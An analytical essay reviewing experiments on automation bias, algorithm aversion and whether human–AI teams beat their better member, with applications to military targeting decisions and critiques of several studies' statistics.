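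Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly four half-hour simulated sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions than those with the alternating one.

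People have a reason to keep checking a system when its performance varies. If a targeting system performs steadily for months, operators may therefore be checking it least when the enemy changes tactics and the system becomes less accurate.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. In this experiment, complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey built on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), explaining both complacency and automation bias as results of how people divide their attention. A busy operator shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. This is usually sensible, because the automated task rarely needs help, but the operator is then looking elsewhere when the automation fails. Parasuraman and Manzey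 concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that practice alone does not remove the effect.

Their account also covers people who look at contrary evidence without taking it in. This differs from never opening the file, and from understanding it but deferring to the machine anyway. A computer log would show that these analysts had opened the file, and an eye tracker could show that they had looked in the right place. Such records can therefore prove that a reviewer failed to check a target, but not that the reviewer checked it properly.

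Two examples from outside the laboratory involve driving. Kahn and colleagues recount that Tesla's then president tested Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver died in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot. Investigators found that he had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

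### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids and found that people performed better when the aid was more reliable. Below about 70 percent reliability, they did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, which suggests that busy people depended more on the aid.

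Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75 percent reliability, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. They add that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone, so people also tend to rely too little on good aids.

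The reliability threshold must depend on how well people do alone, so 70 percent is not a suitable general standard for buying targeting software. In Skitka's experiment, unaided students got 84 percent of events right, and an aid had to be right about 80 percent of the time to break even. A single reliability figure also combines misses with false alarms, and it can look high simply because targets are rare.

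An unreliable aid can also cause errors in a different task. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had people fly a simulated drone while searching the ground and watching for system failures. One group had no aid for detecting the failures, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60 percent reliable. Participants whose aid tended to miss failures looked away from the ground search, while those whose aid tended to give false alarms were slower to turn to the system display after an alert. An unreliable system monitor could therefore cause a drone crew to overlook a child on the ground.

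### Redirecting a cruise missile

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested automation bias on a weapons task. The US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 of them in a single strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar, an operator would have to choose quickly which missile to redirect. The choice depended on each missile's remaining flight time and the importance of the target it would abandon.

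Sixty-four engineering students took part after about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz. They worked from a printed table of missiles and targets and circled the missile they would redirect, while fellow students timed them. Each student did one scenario in which symbols on the table showed an algorithm's ranking of the possible missiles, and one without these recommendations. For half the students, the scenario with recommendations included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

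Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. The recommendations made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.22). However, students who had recommendations gave wrong answers significantly more often when the recommendation was wrong (p = 0.024).

This suggests automation bias but does not isolate it. Students who received a wrong recommendation also had to work an extra piece of intelligence into their decision, which may have made the problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain do not report how students without recommendations did on that problem. Sarter and Schroeder, whom they cite, made a fairer comparison in an experiment on ice forming on aircraft. Compared with unaided pilots, those given accurate advice did better and those given wrong advice did worse.

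The new target was valid in every scenario of the Tomahawk experiment, so a student who chose the wrong missile had not misidentified anyone, and the result is about supervising weapons. Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the recommendations from the next prototype, which would list the missiles able to reach a new target and leave the choice to the operator. This avoided the risk of biased choices but gave up the gain in speed, the only clear benefit they had measured.

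### Doctors and advice that is hard to check

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in *Automation Bias* (2012). In the studies whose results they could pool, wrong advice raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. A doctor who would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases without advice would therefore be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice. The effect is much smaller than in Skitka's experiment, where the unaided students almost never erred on the events in question.

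Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, found automation bias even when people had a single task, although the cockpit experiments had suggested that it appears only when people are doing several things at once. They proposed that the bias depends on how much mental work it takes to check the advice. This would explain why the people who only had to monitor in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues did so well, since they could check the automation by glancing at a gauge. A doctor checking a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning behind it, and checking a target is usually closer to the doctor's task. To verify that the person carrying a phone is a fighter, an analyst might need a translator, the phone's history and several hours of video.

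Automation bias can greatly reduce accuracy when checking depends on expert judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

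These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the higher figures come from scans with correct advice, which probably helped. A fair measure would compare wrong advice with no advice. The difference between the two groups of radiologists is more informative. Experience protected radiologists considerably, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

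Clinicians also defer to machines when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. They rejected it in the rest, so human review prevented most of the potential harm.

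### Newer AI systems

Most of this research used simple alarms or simulated advice. *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies from the previous decade to see whether the findings hold for modern AI. The review confirmed some of the earlier findings and found that users' expertise, their understanding of AI and the difficulty of checking its output also matter. Explanations from the AI sometimes increased misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

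Language models might make automation bias worse because they write fluently and sound sure of themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a leading language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Testing whether fluency is responsible would require giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis in confident prose and in a plainer form.

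Another open question is whether people defer to AI more than they would to a human adviser. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), including three from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real photographs or computer-generated, and gave them guidance on each face. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, some participants were led to believe that the guidance came from 100 human experts, and others that it came from an algorithm trained for the task. In both groups, the guidance was right exactly half of the time, which is no better than guessing.

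Whether the guidance came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how often they agreed with it. They were right about 66 percent of the time with AI guidance and 67 percent with human guidance. They agreed with AI guidance on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with human guidance on 46.9. An earlier group without guidance had been right 67 percent of the time.

Participants in the experiment by Pearson and colleagues apparently could not tell good guidance from bad. They agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude from this that participants used the guidance strategically, but the figures do not support that conclusion. Someone who ignored the guidance and was right 67 percent of the time would agree with about 26.8 of the correct predictions and 13.2 of the wrong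 ones, a gap of 13.6, compared with the participants' gap of 13. The participants agreed with the guidance on about four more faces in each set of 40 than that person would.

Participants were right about 76 percent of the time on faces with correct guidance and about 57 percent of the time on faces with wrong guidance. Average accuracy hid this influence because the guidance was right exactly half of the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. An army that measured only its analysts' average accuracy before and after installing new software could similarly conclude that the software had no effect, even though it had changed many individual decisions.

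Pearson and colleagues did find one difference between AI and human advice. Among participants given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but trust in other people showed no such link among those given human guidance. This is only a correlation, and participants filled in the questionnaires after the task, so the task may have affected their answers. Still, the result suggests that the average response to AI advice may hide large differences between enthusiasts and sceptics.

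### When people trust a machine too little

Researchers noticed early that people also ignore machines that work well. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and blamed disuse mostly on frequent false alarms, which lead people to stop trusting the alarms.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, participants chose whether to tie a bonus to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

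Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They did so for numerical estimates and for forecasts of which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had. A new user may therefore trust an algorithm too much at first and too little after seeing it make mistakes. A single mistake that the user notices could affect their trust more than a long record of accuracy.

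Logg and colleagues also tested US national security professionals who made forecasts for their work. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This qualifies the pilot and radiologist studies, because expertise can protect people from a machine's errors but can also lead them to discard advice that is better than their own judgement.

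### How far the results carry over to targeting

Participants in these experiments usually faced few consequences for mistakes. Pearson's participants received £5 however well they did. Soldiers deciding whether to kill someone might check more carefully, although the heart recordings and the Autopilot crash show that people can fail to check a machine even when a patient's health or their own life depends on it. High stakes may instead reduce false positives but not misses, because firing a weapon is irreversible and an operator might therefore demand more evidence before accepting the label "hostile" than before accepting "friendly". None of the experiments above tests this.

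The participants also had unusually good checks. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so following the aid against the gauges was clearly a mistake. An analyst comparing a machine's label with blurred drone video has no check that reliable and will probably defer to the machine more often, though some of that deference will be reasonable. The 65 percent of wrong instructions that the students followed therefore does not estimate the share of wrong targets an analyst would approve.

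Experience with one system may also affect how much people trust another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. A unit that has used reliable software to recognise tanks could make the same mistake with newer software for recognising fighters among civilians, which is a much harder task.

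Operators in combat also receive much less feedback. Experimenters can reveal an algorithm's mistakes immediately, and seeing those mistakes made people averse to it in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Analysts may never learn that a strike killed the wrong person, and the damage assessment may even make them think they were right, as it did after the strike on the truck near Raqqa. They will more often notice harmless mistakes, such as a cow labelled as a vehicle on the screen. Their trust could therefore fall because of trivial errors but not serious ones.

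Workload and time pressure probably make the laboratory results more relevant, because complacency was worst when people had several tasks, as combat operators usually do. In the Tomahawk experiment, recommendations also saved time. Participants in the experiments could not use that time to take on more cases, because the experimenters had fixed the number. A commander can have analysts use it to check each target more thoroughly or to approve more targets.

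## Pooled studies of whether teams beat the better partner

Experiments on human–machine teams use such different tasks, machines and participants that no single one can show how teams usually perform. In a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. They found that, on average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

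### How the experiments were compared

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria, and these contained 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or scored it in several ways, so together they produced 370 comparisons.

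The researchers converted each comparison into an effect size so that they could pool scores as different as accuracy and completion time. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Suppose people working alone label 70 percent of images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect size of 0.5 would mean that the team averaged 75 percent.

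The teams' average effect size was 0.64 compared with people alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), or about 6 points better in this example. It was −0.23 compared with the better partner (−0.39 to −0.07), or about 2 points worse. Malone told MIT Sloan that this was "our most surprising finding".

The negative figure compares teams with the better partner in each experiment, so it does not show that teams usually did worse than both partners. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better than the AI alone by an average of 0.30, although this difference was not statistically significant. The AI was the better partner in 249 comparisons and the person in 121, so a team could beat the AI in an experiment and still do worse than the person. Results also varied widely. The team beat both partners in 140 of 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, or 44 percent.

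Both averages may be somewhat biased. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which suggests that researchers published favourable results more readily, so 0.64 may be too high. The comparison with the better partner showed no such pattern, but it slightly understates how well teams do. When a person and a machine are about equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in a given experiment, and the team is then compared with whichever scored higher by luck.

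### Beating people but losing to the machine

Suppose a person and a machine each decide whether 100 images show a target. Only the machine is wrong on 14 images, only the person is wrong on 24, and both are wrong on 6, so the machine makes 20 errors and the person makes 30. If the person sees the machine's answers but cannot tell which to trust, they might keep their own answer on half of the 14 and half of the 24. That corrects 7 of the machine's errors and adds 12, so the team makes 25 errors, fewer than the person but more than the machine. A more discerning person who corrected 10 errors and added only 6 would bring the total down to 16, fewer than either makes alone.

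Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues found the first pattern when people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the team 69 percent. An experimenter who hadn't tested the AI alone would have reported the team's 14-point gain over people and missed its 4-point loss to the AI.

Automation bias alone cannot explain this kind of loss, because a person who accepted every machine answer would make exactly the machine's errors. When only two answers are possible, the person must have overridden more of the machine's correct answers than its wrong ones, as happened in four of Campagner and colleagues' medical datasets.

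*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model alone outperformed 78 percent of them on one measure of accuracy. Seeing the model's output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

### Which partner was better alone

The strongest predictor of a team's success was which partner was better alone. Teams beat both partners when people were better (average effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (average −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues' experiment shows both results with an AI of the same accuracy. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent.

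In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but much of the pattern would appear without it, because when the person is the better partner, the team only has to beat the person alone, and AI advice usually helped people. In their separate analyses of the two groups, teams improved on people alone by 0.39 where the person was better and by 0.73 where the AI was better. People therefore gained more from a better adviser, but their teams still did worse than the AI alone.

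Armed forces are most likely to buy targeting software for tasks it does better than their analysts. The pooled results suggest that, on those tasks, an analyst using the software would usually make better decisions than an analyst alone but worse ones than the software alone.

### Decisions and creative tasks

Teams also did worse on decisions than on creative work. The average effect size against the better partner was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people chose from a set of options or gave a number, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing text. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and is not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made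 the whole decision.

Approving a target is a decision task, but results varied with the type of answer and the type of material. Teams did worse than the better partner when the answer was one of two options (−0.53) and about as well when the material was images (0.07). Both conditions roughly describe an analyst deciding whether a vehicle in a drone video is hostile. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so their results do not show which would matter more.

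Teams did not do significantly better when the AI explained its answers, when it stated its confidence, or when the people were experts, though designers often rely on all three. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

### Re-analysis and stronger AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 studies and argued that most had given people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten studies told participants the correct answer during the main task. The average effect size against the better partner was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and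 feedback lets them learn which explanations to believe.

None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps only if it is accurate and timely. Wartime analysts seldom get such feedback, so their situation is closer to the experiments with the worse results. They could get it in training, on images whose correct labels the instructors know.

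The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled mostly used older kinds of AI. Results seemed to improve over time, averaging −0.56 for studies published in 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. The same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) have since pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis. As before, teams beat people alone (0.53) but lost to the better partner (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

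Stronger AI has therefore not changed the overall pattern so far. The newer figure is not clearly worse than the earlier −0.23, since the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ. It comes from peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so most probably tested weaker models than those available in late 2026. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, so most experiments on generative AI still cannot show whether adding a person improved or worsened the AI's results.

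Better machines give people better advice but leave them fewer errors to correct. If a machine makes 20 errors in 100 cases, a reviewer who catches 11 of them improves the result even if they wrongly override 10 correct decisions. If the machine makes only 2 errors, a reviewer who catches both still makes the result worse if they wrongly override 3 correct decisions.

Reviews of medical AI have reached similar conclusions. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 clinical studies and found that AI generally helped clinicians but that teams seldom beat both partners, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Teams gained more when clinicians saw the AI's output while examining the case than when they judged it themselves first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. The finding about timing suggests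 that an armed force may lose some accuracy if it records an analyst's independent judgement before showing the machine's. But seeing the output immediately may help mainly by making people follow it more, which would do harm whenever the machine was wrong.

### What a weaker person can add

A person who is worse than the machine overall can still improve the result by knowing something the machine does not. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, physical therapists assessed patients' rehabilitation. Working alone, the therapists were right 75 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. When the therapists told the AI which features mattered for a particular patient, and the AI then made the assessment, accuracy rose to 93 percent. The targeting equivalent might be an analyst who knows that a warehouse has become a shelter and enters this before the software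 scores the building. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites several methods for using contextual knowledge that people have and the machine lacks.

A person who is less accurate than an AI can also help the team by making different errors. Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. The system gave the person only the images that the person was predicted to classify better than the AI. People alone classified 67 percent of the images correctly, the AI alone 75 percent and the team 84 percent. A military force could not copy this arrangement unchanged if a person had to approve every strike, because nobody reviewed the images that the AI classified.

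Berger and colleagues write that teams reliably beat both partners when a formula combines independent human and AI judgements. This suggests that people often have something to add, but that much of it is lost when they have to decide for themselves how far to trust the machine. Byun and Wilder describe a model by Steyvers and colleagues that identifies when a person and a machine together should beat several people or several machines. A second copy of the same software would repeat the first copy's errors, so adding an analyst who is less accurate than the software could help more.

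Dividing the work does not always help. Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries that an AI had drafted. People scored 5.5 out of 7 when editing and 5.8 when they wrote the summaries alone. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain over the better partner was not statistically significant. *AutoAnalysis* found only a correlation between dividing the work and better results.

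### How far the averages apply to targeting

The published data don't show how many of the pooled experiments involved rare, irreversible or adversarial decisions, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not classify them that way. Probably none of the decisions were irreversible, since Berger and colleagues found that all 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments in which participants had only one task. Some tasks, including detecting fake reviews and screening baggage X-rays, involve an opponent in real life, but baggage screening supplied only 3 of the comparisons. Only 2 comparisons tested a system that acted unless a person vetoed it, so the averages describe people in the loop and provide almost no evidence about people on the loop.

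The experiments were also too short to study rare targets. Participants judged a median of 30 cases. If one candidate in a hundred were a real target, about three quarters of people judging 30 would never see one.

Another problem is that average accuracy treats a false positive and a miss as equally bad. A reviewer of an earlier version of the 2024 paper argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare, serious errors, and that average performance does not capture this benefit (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that it may be worth including people who prevent such errors even if the AI is more accurate on average. They proposed that future studies weight errors by their consequences.

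Some medical reviews report misses and false positives separately. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79 percent of cancers with AI and 66 percent without it. They wrongly flagged 13 percent of healthy cases with AI and 18 percent without it. AI assistance seems to have reduced both kinds of error, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant. These figures compare clinicians with and without AI, so they do not show whether the AI would have done better alone.

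Treating one kind of error as worse than the other could reverse a result. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are real targets, a machine alone might make 15 false positives and 15 misses, while a team makes 5 false positives and 35 misses. The team is less accurate overall, with 40 errors against 30, but a commander who thought a false positive more than twice as bad as a miss would prefer the team.

Here too, the machine alone might do better than the team with a higher threshold. If its scores follow bell curves, allowing only 5 false positives would produce about 27 misses, fewer than the team's 35. But if the machine gave an ambulance a very high score as a troop carrier, a higher threshold would not prevent the error, while a reviewer who recognised the ambulance would. The pooled averages do not show how often reviewers catch such errors.

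## Experiments on identifying targets with machine advice

In a small group of experiments that come closer to targeting, people identify something as hostile or friendly, receive advice from a machine and may then change their answer. The experimenters know the correct answer in each case and record people's decisions before and after the advice, so they can see which decisions it changed. In one experiment, officer cadets gave up roughly a tenth of their correct identifications when an algorithm wrongly contradicted them. In another, online volunteers gave up about 70 percent. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people could check the advice and had the skill to do so.

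### Early work on combat identification

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students worked with or without an automated aid that was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Errors from trusting the aid were about twice as common as errors from ignoring it, with rates of 0.27 and 0.13. They were more common at every level of reliability, even 60 percent, which is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

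Canada's defence research agency studied aids for individual soldiers, hoping to reduce friendly fire. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three of the agency's experiments on trust. Users' trust in an aid guided how much they used it, but did not always match its accuracy. Users became better at telling targets from non-targets when the display degraded a graphic to show how reliable the aid was. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its display was integrated rather than separate.

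Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes how the agency also tested automatic target detection for rifles. The experimenters told participants how reliable the detector was, usually from 50 to 100 percent, and how likely it was to pick out a soldier rather than a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told the magazine that participants detected targets much better with the detector, whatever its bias. Those who knew about the bias also tended to identify targets in line with it.

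Hollands described an improvement only in finding figures in a scene, though Motherboard concluded that the system helped soldiers shoot better. Deciding whether a figure is a civilian is a different task. If a detector is biased towards the answer "soldier" and its user is too, the user will miss fewer soldiers but shoot more civilians, unless sensitivity (the ability to tell the two apart) also rises.

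### An aircraft task in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using defining features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten scored rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. The last five rounds were harder than the first five.

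After giving their first answer in each round, respondents usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the team member either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through them, and the recommendation was either right or wrong. These three variables combined to make eight conditions. In a ninth condition, respondents received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

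Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn then looked at how this varied with people's background in AI, an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it. Their statistical model predicts that people with the least background would change their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better-judged reliance among people who know a lot. They compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

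The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title suggests, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The rise from 20 to 25 percent could come entirely from people correcting their own mistakes, and the fall to 16 percent could come from experts rejecting good advice. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few respondents. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

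An appendix to the paper has better evidence. It reports what share of the answers that advice changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, were corrections. Among people who had scored below 60 percent in practice, this share rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. The advice was right as often as it was wrong, so if someone identified half the aircraft correctly and changed answers at random, about half of those changes would be corrections. Among people who were poor at the task, those who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to follow its advice.

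Most respondents were poor at identifying aircraft. They got an average of 2.65 out of five right in practice, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with a first answer when an adviser that has supposedly been extensively tested disagrees. Respondents who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

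The description of the adviser also affected how often people changed their answers. They did so most often for a well-tested human analyst. They preferred the algorithm to the human only when both were still being tested, perhaps because they expected an untrained person to make more mistakes than unfinished software.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they measured automation bias directly, by counting the rounds in which a respondent switched from their first answer to incorrect AI advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer from the guide.

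The paper gives two pairs of figures for the same behaviour, and they differ by a factor of about two.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Switches as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted share of wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The lower pair of percentages is the number of switches divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. It would therefore fall if the algorithm made fewer mistakes, even if its users remained just as easy to mislead. The higher pair is a better measure of how often wrong advice succeeds. It comes from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

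Even the higher pair understates the influence of wrong advice, because it includes rounds in which the respondent's first answer was already wrong and could not switch from right to wrong. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets started with a correct answer in about 200 of their roughly 258 wrong-advice rounds and gave it up in 20, or 10 percent. The public started with a correct answer in about 414 of 796 rounds and gave it up in 143, or 35 percent. These are rough estimates, because respondents had less time and a worse view than during practice. They suggest the published figures make the gap between the groups look smaller than it was, since a larger share of the cadets' first answers were correct.

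The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because the model's 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public) do not overlap. But the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes. The scoring also treats the two kinds of targeting error alike, so it does not show whether wrong advice more often led people to call a friendly aircraft hostile or a hostile one friendly.

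### Why the figures for algorithm aversion mislead

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and members of the public in 45.1 percent. The numbers do not support their conclusions that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm and that both were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

The 45.1 percent is 718 of the 1,592 rounds. The advice was right in only about 796 rounds, so this figure would mean that the public rejected it in 90 percent of the rounds where it was right. If their first answer was wrong each time they rejected it, they would have started wrong at least 90 percent of the time in those rounds, compared with about 50 percent if they had guessed. The cadets' 229 rejections imply a similarly absurd error rate.

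This must be because the paper defines following advice as switching to it. A respondent who correctly identified an aircraft, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept the same answer did not switch, so the paper apparently counted that respondent as averse. Real aversion was possible only in rounds where the respondent was wrong at first and the algorithm was right. If first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, cadets had only about 60 such rounds, compared with about 380 for the public. Two groups with very different rates of aversion could therefore have almost the same published figure.

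Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Their warning does not cover cases where a person and the algorithm agreed, which are evidence of neither distrust nor confidence. To measure aversion properly, they would need to report how often people kept a wrong first answer after the algorithm gave the right one.

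### Was it the cadets' training?

The paper suggests that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions made the cadets harder to mislead, but says it cannot prove this. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further and presents the benefit of training as a finding, although the experiment did not train anyone. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests such training could be effective, and that the cadets' own training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

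Skill at the task is a simpler explanation. Cadets knew from the practice rounds that they were usually right, while most of the public had learned that they were close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five two-way choices are a poor measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time has a 50% chance of getting at least three right, so the adjustment probably fails to account for much of the difference in skill.

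The two surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and chatbots became widespread in between. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They are right about recognising aircraft, but the experiment measures willingness to follow an algorithm. Anyone who had seen a chatbot invent facts might have been warier by 2025, whether or not they attended West Point. On one relevant question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, the cadets were more sceptical than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 27.

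The groups differed in other ways that the model does not account for. The public sample came from nine countries. The cadets had chosen a military career and passed a selective admission process. Of the cadets invited, 45 percent completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who volunteered may have been more careful than their classmates.

The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public, but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for which group people belonged to. This counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. It is not decisive, because the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, and the relationship in the nine-country survey was a curve.

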